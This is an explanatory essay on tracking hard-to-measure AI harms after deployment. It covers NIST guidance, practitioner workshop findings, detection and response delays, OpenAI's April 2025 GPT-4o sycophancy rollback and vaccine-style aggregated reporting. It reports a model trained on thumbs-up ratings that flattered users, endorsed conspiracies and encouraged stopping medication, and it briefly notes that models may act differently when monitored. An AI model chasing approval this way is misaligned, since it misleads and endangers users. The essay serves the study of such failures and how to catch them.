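# Tracking AI Risks That Are Hard to Measure and Detecting New Harms Early

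## Why some AI risks go untracked, and where the delay arises

Companies that build AI systems test them before release and, to varying degrees, monitor them afterwards. Post-deployment monitoring is any measurement of an AI system or its effects once people are using it. It works well for things a computer can count, such as crashes, response times or the share of requests that a filter blocks, but badly for harms that have no agreed unit of measurement, build up over months, affect one user in many thousands, or affect people who never use the product. Such harms can continue for a long time before anyone counts them, and they do more damage the longer this takes.

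A harm is damage that has occurred, and a risk is a harm that may occur, weighed by how likely it is and how bad it would be. An icy doorstep is a risk, and the broken wrist of a postman who slipped on it is a harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses "risk" in much the same way. It follows ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, rather than the broader ISO 31000, which defines risk as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The choice matters for tracking because a company that weighs risk only against its own objectives has little reason to record damage that doesn't affect them.

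An emergent harm appears only once a system is in use, because it arises from how people, institutions or other systems interact with it. For example, if a navigation app sends every driver down the same quiet side street to save two minutes, the street fills with traffic even though each route is reasonable on its own. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, while a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. If a pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer to take double the right dose and the customer falls ill after taking it, that is an incident. If the pharmacist happens to overhear and corrects the advice, it is a near miss and probably goes unrecorded.

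A proxy measure is something easy to count that stands in for what one wants to know, as when a diner uses a restaurant's star rating to judge how clean its kitchen is. A feedback loop exists when information about a system's effects reaches people who can change the system, and they change it in response. For example, a tenant reports a dead light on the stairs and the landlord replaces the bulb. If nobody reads the reports, there is no feedback loop, no matter how many tenants send them.

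### What NIST asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed the problem in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Three items under "measure" concern tracking risks over time. The *Measure* chapter of NIST's accompanying playbook contains their wording and suggested actions.

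In Measure 3.1, NIST asks organisations to have the methods, staff and documents to identify and track risks regularly, including unanticipated and emergent ones. It asks them to consider both how a system was meant to perform and how it performs in real use. The suggested actions include comparing reports from users and communities with the organisation's internal measures, and tracking how long staff take to respond to errors.

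Measure 3.2 deals with risks that current techniques cannot easily assess or for which no metric exists yet. Here NIST asks organisations to consider ways of tracking the risk anyway, and suggests several:

- recourse, meaning a way for people to contest a faulty output, so that each complaint also leaves a record;
- bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find (Twitter ran one for algorithmic bias in 2021);
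- human-centred design and user research, in which staff study how people actually use the product;
- work with affected communities, some of whose members may never use the product themselves.

NIST also recommends making a named person or team responsible for tracking emergent risks. Under Measure 3.3, organisations should give users and affected communities channels to report problems and appeal outcomes, and build what they learn into their evaluation metrics. A channel can formally exist without working in practice, so NIST suggests measuring how many people use it and how many know about it.

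This advice is sensible but has some weaknesses. Measure 3.2 only calls for organisations to "consider" tracking approaches, a weaker demand than those before and after it. Under the playbook, organisations should also document the rate of occurrence and severity of hard-to-measure risks before go/no-go decisions, but it does not explain how to determine a rate without a metric. None of the three items sets a deadline. The most practical request may be a more modest one in Measure 1.1, that organisations document which identified risks they will not measure and why, since this leaves at least some record for later investigators.

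All of it is voluntary. NIST describes the playbook as "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety", and organisations may use as much or as little of it as they like. NIST is also revising the framework, and in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Without a federal AI law, companies still rely on the framework. According to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026), tech lobbyists feared that the revision would cut guidelines that businesses had spent time and money on. None of the subjects marked for removal appears in Measure 3.1 to 3.3, so the tracking items may well survive.

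### Six reasons for not tracking

Practitioners describe a wide gap between this kind of advice and what they can do. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected their accounts for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office within NIST. The office published the work in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). It had held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 attendees from companies, universities and evaluation firms. The team also expanded a literature review from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and excerpts from the papers went into the same six categories of monitoring.

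| Category | Question | A difficulty that attendees or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers to check against arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Operators know little about who the users are and what they intend |
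| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when someone is monitoring it |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to laws and rules? | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Incident logs miss harm that spreads thinly over thousands of people |

Operational and compliance monitoring came up least. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while the reverse was true for security. Rao and colleagues suggest the difference over human factors may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. These shares reflect what people chose to talk about in spring 2025, as note-takers recorded it, and don't show how often each kind of monitoring fails.

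The practitioners' accounts and some arithmetic support six reasons why a risk goes untracked: people have not agreed on what to count, the harm is rare, it builds up slowly, there is nothing to compare it with, it occurs where the operator cannot see it, or the people who could track it lack the money or the motive.

Problems with definitions arise early. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop attendee said. Paeth and colleagues point out in one of the reviewed papers that even "AI incident" has no settled meaning. Each incident database applies its own criteria. Harms that nobody has listed also have no metrics, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Where direct metrics are missing, people rely on proxies. Attendees named two hazards of doing so, the streetlight effect (searching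 where data already exist) and Goodhart's law (a statistic loses its value once people treat it as a target). A system can do well on its proxies and still do harm, as happened with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT.

Rarity defeats testing even where everyone agrees on the definition. Suppose a chatbot does a certain kind of harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a team runs 3,000 independent test conversations before release. Each test has a 0.9999 chance of passing without the harm, so the chance that all of them do is

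0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.74.

The team therefore sees no harm about 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, it needs about 30,000 tests, which is the n for which 0.9999^n = 0.05. Dividing three by the rate gives approximately the same number. By the same rule, finding no harm in 3,000 tests excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 1 in 1,000. If the product then handles ten million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means a thousand of them are harmful.

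Thirty thousand is also optimistic. If reviewers recognise the harm only half the time, the number doubles. If the tests are rewordings of a hundred prompts, they are far from independent and may provide little more information than the original hundred. If the harm arises only after weeks of daily use, short test conversations will not produce it, however many are run. Detecting that a harm has become more common is also much harder than seeing it once. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update has doubled the rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need to check about 235,000 conversations from each version. Computers can easily generate that many conversations, but judging them correctly is harder.

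Slow harms can also go undetected because each change is too small to trigger an alarm. If workers' unaided accuracy falls by 1% of its value each month after they start using an AI tool, it will be down by about 11% after a year, but a monitor that looks for a 5% drop from one month to the next will never raise an alarm. Catching the decline requires a comparison with a fixed starting point, so teams have to store old measurements and repeat them in the same way for a long time. Attendees complained about this overhead. They also asked how to document "interpretive drift", their term for the way people change their own behaviour as they use a system. Vendors also keep releasing new versions, so the one a team has followed for a year may no longer be on sale.

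Often there is no baseline to measure change against. One attendee asked, "Were performance baselines established?", and others wanted agreed thresholds beyond which a departure from the baseline would trigger a review. A comparison group can be just as hard to find. Among a hundred million chatbot users, many will have a mental-health crisis in any given month whatever the chatbot does, and their number means little without the rate among similar people who do not use it. NIST suggests, under Measure 3.1, comparing an AI system's risks with those of simpler models or of human performance. This helps with tasks that people also do, such as reading scans, but less with a product that has no predecessor. A company that gives an update to all its users on the same day also loses the easiest comparison, between users who have the update and users who do not.

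Some harm goes untracked because the operator cannot see it. A developer that sells access to its model through other businesses does not know how people use it unless those businesses monitor that use and share what they find. Staff use AI services at work through personal accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters are public, and run it where its developer cannot see it. The people harmed may not be users. Suppose an employer's screening software lowers one group's chance of an interview by two percentage points. Among 10,000 applicants from that group, 200 would miss out on an interview, and none of them could tell from a rejection letter. Paeth and colleagues ask how an incident report could capture harm that is "distributed across thousands of people and potentially unobservable at the individual level". Rao and colleagues list this as a gap and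 offer no answer. To keep their study tractable, they also limit it to the AI system and its immediate components, leaving out broader social and economic indicators, where some of this damage would be visible.

The last difficulties are money and motive, which probably make all the others worse. Attendees spoke of the cost of comprehensive monitoring, especially when a person has to review the output, of months spent waiting for approval of a field study, and of a "lack of incentives to report incidents". Their point about incentives is harder to dismiss than their concern about cost, since one would expect people who work on monitoring to ask for a bigger budget. A company that looks for harms has more to disclose, and when it publishes one, it takes on the bad press and legal exposure itself while much of the benefit goes to other companies and their users.

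### From onset to action

There are six steps from the start of a harm to its remedy. Onset is when the harm begins. A signal is an observation suggesting that a harm may be occurring, before anyone has confirmed it. Detection comes when someone able to act recognises the harm. Attribution establishes that a particular AI system contributed to it. A decision follows, and then a corrective action. The detection delay is the time from onset to detection, and the response delay is the time from detection to corrective action.

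Suppose a city office uses an AI system to summarise applications for housing benefit. A new version, installed on 1 March, starts omitting the medical notes from one summary in 200. On 20 March the first wrongly refused applicant appeals. On 10 June a supervisor notices that several appeals share the same fault. Technicians run old files through both versions, and on 1 July they trace the fault to the update. On 20 July the managers decide to return to the earlier version, and the vendor restores it on 1 August. The detection delay is 101 days and the response delay is 52. A better complaint form would have helped little, because the office already had a signal in its files for 82 of the 101 days, but someone reading the appeals side by side would have found the fault nearly three months sooner.

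Each step can stall. It may be impossible to determine when a harm began if the vendor changes the model without notice, or if the harm builds up too gradually to have a clear start. AI systems also tend to give different outputs for the same input, so a technician who tries to reproduce an incorrect summary may get a correct one.

Problems go unreported when people do not know that anything went wrong, do not know where to report it, or find reporting too much trouble. In the example, applicants who were refused and accepted the decision gave no signal. Automated surveys do not make up for these missing reports. Attendees expected most users to ignore them and the unhappy ones to reply.

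Someone can also notice a warning sign but have no clear way to report it. Attendees said it was unclear what should happen after someone detected an anomaly, and one did not know whether to report odd model behaviour through the same channel as an ordinary security flaw. A harm that a help-desk worker has spotted but cannot pass on is still undetected by the definition above.

Attribution stalls because different organizations hold the evidence. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that accurately assessing AI's impact requires evidence that causally connects its use with its effects. They want governments to combine information on where companies have built models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents follow. At present, a developer may hold the model's logs, another company the application's records, and a hospital or court the record of the injury.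 Privacy law can prevent them from pooling these records, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent. Attribution was easier for the benefit office because it had both versions of the model and the old files.

Decisions are delayed when it is unclear who has the authority to act. One attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and Rao and colleagues record this as an open question. Thresholds fixed in advance would help, because without them each case turns into an argument about whether the evidence is strong enough, and the harm continues in the meantime. A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually replace it, but open-weight models are, in another attendee's words, "impossible to retract". Even replacing a model quickly does nothing for people the system has already harmed, and the office would still have to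 find and reopen every file it had wrongly refused.

An operator doesn't have to follow the steps in this order. If an action takes little effort and is easy to reverse, the operator can take it first and look for the cause afterwards. If the benefit office had asked on 10 June for the old version to be restored, before anyone had traced the fault, and the vendor had still taken 12 days to restore it, the response delay would have been 12 days instead of 52.

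## A chatbot update that passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving users a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company withdrew it within five days because it flattered people and agreed with them far too often. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that single-mindedly pursues human approval, for instance by making its answers look better to the person judging them without improving them.

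When a user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model said it had potential. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and acknowledges that such behaviour can endanger mental health. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. The alarming answers that users posted are good evidence of what the model would say, but because some people had provoked them on purpose, they are poor evidence of how many people it harmed.

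### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday and completed it on Friday 25 April. It had expected a fairly subtle change and published little about what was in it. Complaints began at once. Staff monitored early usage and feedback for the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

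The detection delay was therefore about three days. The response delay was a few hours for the new system prompt and about two days for the full rollback. Attribution was easy because one company held both versions of the model and the records of its use, and it had made an obvious change just before the complaints began. OpenAI had already changed the prompt and decided on a rollback when its teams met on Monday to work out what had gone wrong.

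The harm may have begun before the April update, contrary to what the discussion so far assumes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that in March, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the emails "got it on our radar".

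The version that OpenAI restored on 28 April, which employees called GG, also dated from late March and was too sycophantic as well. Altman acknowledged on X that more than one recent update had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic, and GG was among them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. A markedly less sycophantic default model, GPT-5, came out on 7 August, 100 days after the rollback ended and more than four months after the March emails.

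### What each test showed

OpenAI separately tested many small changes to GPT-4o's training, combined them into one updated model and then reviewed that model in four ways.

| Step | What OpenAI checked | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks | How the model felt to experts who spent time talking to it ("vibe checks") | Some experts found it slightly off |
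| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether the model would help a malicious user, but also its answers on suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch; no test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the same review inside OpenAI. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, which gave different versions to different users, people preferred the answers from a candidate called HH and were more likely to come back the next day. Then the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and objected that it prolonged the conversation and praised the user too readily.

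Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the problem before the launch, which makes the decision harder to excuse. Nobody disputes that OpenAI relied on good metrics over the unease of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake of all, but otherwise welcomed the company's account as resembling a good post-mortem of a service outage.

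Experts' hunches are often wrong, and a company that cancelled every update that felt odd to someone would release very few. But OpenAI could have checked this one quickly, because sycophancy was common, unlike a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. Suppose the update had raised the share of sycophantic replies from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, a team would need to grade only about 200 conversations from each version, which a few reviewers could read in a day or two. The A/B test had surely produced enough conversations, but nobody was grading them for sycophancy.

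Sycophancy was already a known problem. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, discouraged it, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made any of this research part of its release process. After release, the company's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

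### Thumbs-up as a training signal

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The April update used these ratings in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

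A simplified example shows how a new signal can change the outcome although nobody wants flattery. Let the reward be

R = (1 − w) × P + w × T,

where P is the score from the main signal, T the score from thumbs ratings, and w the weight on the ratings. A frank answer to a weak business plan gets P = 0.8 and T = 0.5. A flattering one gets P = 0.6 and T = 0.9. With w = 0.2 the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66, but with w = 0.4 the flattering one wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The balance tips at w = 1/3. The main signal prefers the frank answer throughout, and it simply no longer has enough weight to decide the matter. OpenAI has not given its real weights, but this is the mechanism it suspects. It believes that the changes, taken together, left its main reward signal with less influence, and that this signal had until then kept sycophancy down.

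OpenAI is fairly cautious about this explanation. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have contributed in combination. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the week of the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams identified the weight on exchanges users had liked as the cause. None of these accounts describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to find out how much of the problem it caused.

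However much the new signal contributed to the problem, it also made the A/B test less informative, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly on thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well in a test of approval, whether or not it is any better for users. Ratings also record only how users feel at the time. Someone whom the chatbot encourages to quit a job without a plan may be delighted with the answer and regret it later, and users can give high ratings even to conversations that harm them. The good A/B result confirmed that training had produced the behavior it rewarded, but it was much weaker evidence about users' welfare than it seemed.

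### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 the company promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, on the strength of proxy measures or qualitative signals if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good";
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision;
- try some updates on volunteers first;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy to the release process;
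- test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI added the sycophancy tests within months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores from an offline test, in which models respond to fixed messages that resemble real traffic and could elicit a bad answer. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. OpenAI also graded a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, and found sycophancy 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users than with GPT-4o. These online figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations, but without the underlying rate, readers cannot tell how much sycophancy remained.

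OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This is a reasonable way to reduce sycophancy, but it repeats the problem with the thumbs ratings if the training and test scores are similar. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, warns that a model trained this way may learn subtler flattery that people fail to notice. Independent tests offer some protection. The developer Tim Duffy had already built one, syco-bench, when VentureBeat published *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*.

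Since then OpenAI has focused more on related problems. In October 2025 it published new evaluation sets after working with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT's default models, has no section on sycophancy. It does test for emotional reliance and for bad responses on mental health and self-harm, using long conversations with simulated users. These tests cover some of the worst things a sycophantic model might do, but they would probably not detect a model that praised every business plan. Publishing the card is at least progress on communication, given how little OpenAI published about the April 2025 update.

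The same card describes a launch that is hard to reconcile with the wording of OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% with the previous default model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. OpenAI released the model anyway, because online tests had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The release differs from April 2025 in an important way, because the online tests looked for bad responses and not only for satisfied users. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult. But a small online test can easily miss a rare harm. With another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's researchers found policy-breaking replies about self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a test would need more than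 600,000 graded replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. OpenAI does not say alongside the online result how many replies it graded.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes formal alignment evaluations of a model's behaviour that can block it even from wide use inside the company, though they mainly test whether agents overstep restrictions. It is difficult to find out whether a tester's unease about personality has ever stopped a launch, because companies rarely announce the updates they cancel. HH had won on measures that included how often people came back, and the commercial pressure to increase use has not gone away. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

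The most substantial improvement may be the method OpenAI described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026). Staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply, have the new model write a replacement, and grade the result. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the predicted rates of bad behaviour typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5. Replaying ordinary conversations with HH and grading them for flattery would very likely have exposed the fault before launch. However, someone has to decide to grade for flattery, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, does not include sycophancy among the 20 categories it tracks. Some forecasts were also badly wrong. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was that replies encouraging emotional reliance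 would fall from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000 turns, but they rose to 32.1.

### How far the quick fix generalises

OpenAI responded well to this one bad update. Users complained, staff read the complaints, and the company removed the model within days. This feedback loop worked without any formal system for collecting reports.

Dai and colleagues doubt that social media would expose other faults as well, because they argue it favours problems that are "amenable to virality". Sycophancy seemed to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, so many people could recognise it from their own experience. Examples also made good posts, because absurd praise is funny and dangerous advice is shocking. If a model gave slightly worse medical answers to speakers of one language, few people would encounter the problem, most of them would have nothing to compare their answers with, and a screenshot would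 attract little attention.

GG is a partial test of this argument. It was also an OpenAI model, had a milder form of the same fault that spring, and stayed in use after HH was gone. OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt, but the company says such changes have a more limited effect than further training. Altman had publicly described the problem, so ignorance does not explain why OpenAI treated the two models differently. It seems more likely that public ridicule made HH too embarrassing to keep, while GG was tolerable and had useful strengths. If so, the visibility of a fault affects how urgently a company acts as well as how soon it notices.

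The harm caused by leaving GG in place is unknown. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They do not link the cases to particular versions of the model, and their count cannot show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

A later and more trivial fault took longer to explain. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in some of its answers asked colleagues to check how often it appeared. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word had risen by 175%. This did not look alarming, and staff did not find the cause until after GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. They then found that "Nerdy", one of the personalities users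 could choose, accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of uses of the word, nearly 80 times as many per reply as in all other replies. A reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favoured metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to replies without that personality. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, about four months after the first count. By then the company had begun training GPT-5.5, which acquired the habit too.

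Goblins did no damage, so the four months reflect low priority at OpenAI as well as the difficulty of finding the cause. But anyone could measure this fault by searching for a word. Excessive agreement that rose slightly with each version would be harder to count and less amusing to report, and several generations of models might share it by the time someone investigated. Faults that nobody notices are also missing from the evidence, because they leave no timeline to study. Dai and colleagues therefore want organisations to collect reports from individuals systematically and look for patterns in them, as the United States already does for vaccines.

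## Turning individual complaints into statistical evidence

The United States has collected reports of suspected vaccine side effects in one national database since November 1990. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) run this database, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Its main purpose, according to the VAERS (2025) data guide, is to give early warning of side effects that testing before approval did not detect.

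The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Vaccine Adverse Events Reporting System* that anyone can submit a report to the system. Federal law requires health care providers and manufacturers to report certain events. The person reporting does not need to know that the vaccine caused the problem, so a single report shows only that someone became ill after a vaccination.

### How reports led to a warning about heart inflammation

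By 11 June 2021, Americans had received about 296 million doses of the two mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. With so many doses, thousands of people would have become ill within a week of vaccination by coincidence, so analysts needed a baseline to compare reports of illness with.

Analysts can compare the number of reports with the number of doses given, but *Comparative safety evaluation of pentavalent (DTaP-IPV-Hib) and hexavalent (DTaP-IPV-Hib-HepB) vaccines in infants* notes that the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) has no count of doses, so that number has to come from other records. Analysts can also compare one vaccine's reports with those for other vaccines. In a CDC presentation, Moro (2015) lists the proportional reporting ratio among the agency's methods. This is the share of one vaccine's reports that mention a symptom, divided by the same share for other vaccines. If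 3% of the reports on one vaccine mention fainting, against 1% for the others, the ratio is 3. The vaccine may cause fainting, or it may just cause fewer sore arms, which would also raise fainting's share of the reports.

The first reports of unexpectedly frequent myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, came from Israel, Spain and the United States in February and March 2021, according to *Myocarditis associated with COVID-19 vaccination*. That was about two or three months after the first vaccine doses. *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* found that males accounted for 73% of the reports of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the tissue around the heart) but only 29% of all reports on COVID-19 vaccines.

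CDC's advisory committee on immunisation met on 23 June to discuss the problem. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace et al., 2021) describes the committee's evidence. VAERS had received 1,226 reports of myocarditis, which in the paper includes pericarditis. For every million second doses, there were 40.6 reports among males aged 12 to 29, 2.4 among older males and 4.2 among females aged 12 to 29. CDC physicians had checked 484 reports on people under 30 and confirmed 323. The committee also had data from a separate system of electronic health records, which do not depend on anyone deciding to file a report. In those records, myocarditis was more common in the week after a dose than three to six weeks after the second dose.

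The committee continued to recommend the vaccines. It estimated that a million second doses given to males aged 12 to 29 would prevent 560 hospital admissions for COVID-19 over 120 days, while 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis would be expected. The FDA added a warning to the fact sheets, and CDC told doctors and patients which symptoms to look for. The response took three to five months from the first signals. Because the reports included age and sex, officials could warn the people most at risk.

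VAERS did this with poor data. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* notes that many people never report side effects, and that more people report them when a vaccine is in the news. Knowingly filing a false report is a federal crime, according to the VAERS page *Report an Adverse Event*, but *what is VAERS and what does it do*, from the Department of Health and Human Services, describes a false report that would still be in the database if its author had not removed it. Since May 2025 the public files have included follow-up reports on the same patient, according to the VAERS guide to interpreting its data, so anyone who just counts reports will count some patients twice. CDC could use such data because it treated the reports as a reason to investigate and then checked medical records.

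### Aggregated individual reporting for AI

Dai, Raji and colleagues, who revised their paper in June 2026, want similar systems for AI. They call the idea aggregated individual reporting. It has three parts:

- individual reports, in which people who use an AI system, or whom it affects, describe specific experiences with it;
- aggregation, in which an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves;
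- action tied to a condition, so that certain results lead the administrator to do something.

The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A developer knows what it changed and when, and can fix the system, but it can also ignore or withhold the results. An outsider has to rely on publicity or the courts to get a system fixed, and often depends on grants. For example, UberCheats, a browser extension that collected data on drivers' pay, no longer exists.

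Bug bounties and flaw disclosure also invite outsiders to report problems, but they usually treat each report separately. This works when one report can prove a flaw, such as a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal another user's data, but one refused loan proves little about discrimination. Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader form of flaw disclosure in 2025, with a worksheet and a sample workflow for reports. Dai, Raji and colleagues would reuse much of this process, but argue that flaw disclosure also needs a way to aggregate reports and act on the results.

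Dai, Raji and colleagues make a similar criticism of the complaint database at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found troubling patterns by analysing the complaints together, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. Outsiders can't easily check this, because a regulator need not say what first drew its attention to a company. They are more impressed by FairFare, a system that collects pay data from rideshare drivers. Its statistics helped the drivers organise and had a direct effect on legislation.

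The third part of the proposal is the least developed. In one hypothetical example, a reporting system for ChatGPT would lead to a rollback if it revealed dangerous sycophancy on a wide scale, like that of the April 2025 update. But the proposal does not specify how many reports would establish that the problem was this widespread. An earlier paper does offer a numerical threshold for one kind of harm.

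### When a group's share of reports is too high

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, ask whether a system harms some groups more often than others. Their test compares two shares. Let p be a group's share of everyone the system affects, and q its share of the reports. The test looks for groups with

q > β × p,

where β is a factor that the administrator chooses. With β = 1.75, a group that makes up 20% of loan applicants exceeds the limit if it files more than 35% of the complaints.

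People do not always report harm, and some report when there was none, so a high share of reports doesn't by itself show a high rate of harm. To connect the two, Dai, Gradu and colleagues use the ratio of reports to cases of harm. Call this ratio ρ for the whole population and ρ_G for the group. By Bayes' rule, q/p equals the group's reporting rate divided by the population's. A reporting rate is the rate of harm multiplied by the number of reports per case, so

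q/p = RR × (ρ_G / ρ),

where RR, the relative risk, is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Suppose the group files at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the population does, so that ρ_G/ρ is no larger than b. If q/p is at least β, it follows that

RR ≥ β / b.

In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, which means the group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average.

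Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 5,000 of 100,000 applicants and receives 1,000 complaints, one for every five wrong refusals. One group of 20,000 applicants files 350 of those complaints. If its members are 25% more likely than average to complain about a wrong refusal, they file one complaint for every four, so their 350 complaints represent 1,400 wrong refusals. That is 7% of the group, compared with 5% of all applicants.

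If every group reports a tenth as often, the ratio q/p stays the same, but the administrator waits ten times as long for the same number of reports. Unequal reporting is a bigger problem. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports each case half as often has a ratio of exactly 1, so the test will not detect the disparity. Dai, Raji and colleagues cite studies of existing reporting systems in which different groups reported different kinds of problem at different rates. The groups least likely to report may well include those that suffer the most harm.

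The administrator has to assume a value for b, because the reports alone are not enough to estimate it. A separate survey could help, for instance by asking a random sample of applicants whether the lender refused them and whether they complained.

False reports also count towards ρ_G, so an organised campaign can make any reasonable b wrong. Suppose a group with 20% of the applicants suffers no extra harm and files 200 of 1,000 honest complaints. Another 231 fake complaints in its name would push its share of complaints above 35%. A campaign could also hide harm. If the group had honestly filed 400 of the 1,000, 143 fake complaints from people outside the group would bring its share below 35%. Asking for proof, such as a refusal letter or a chat transcript, would make both kinds of campaign harder, but it would also discourage some honest people from reporting.

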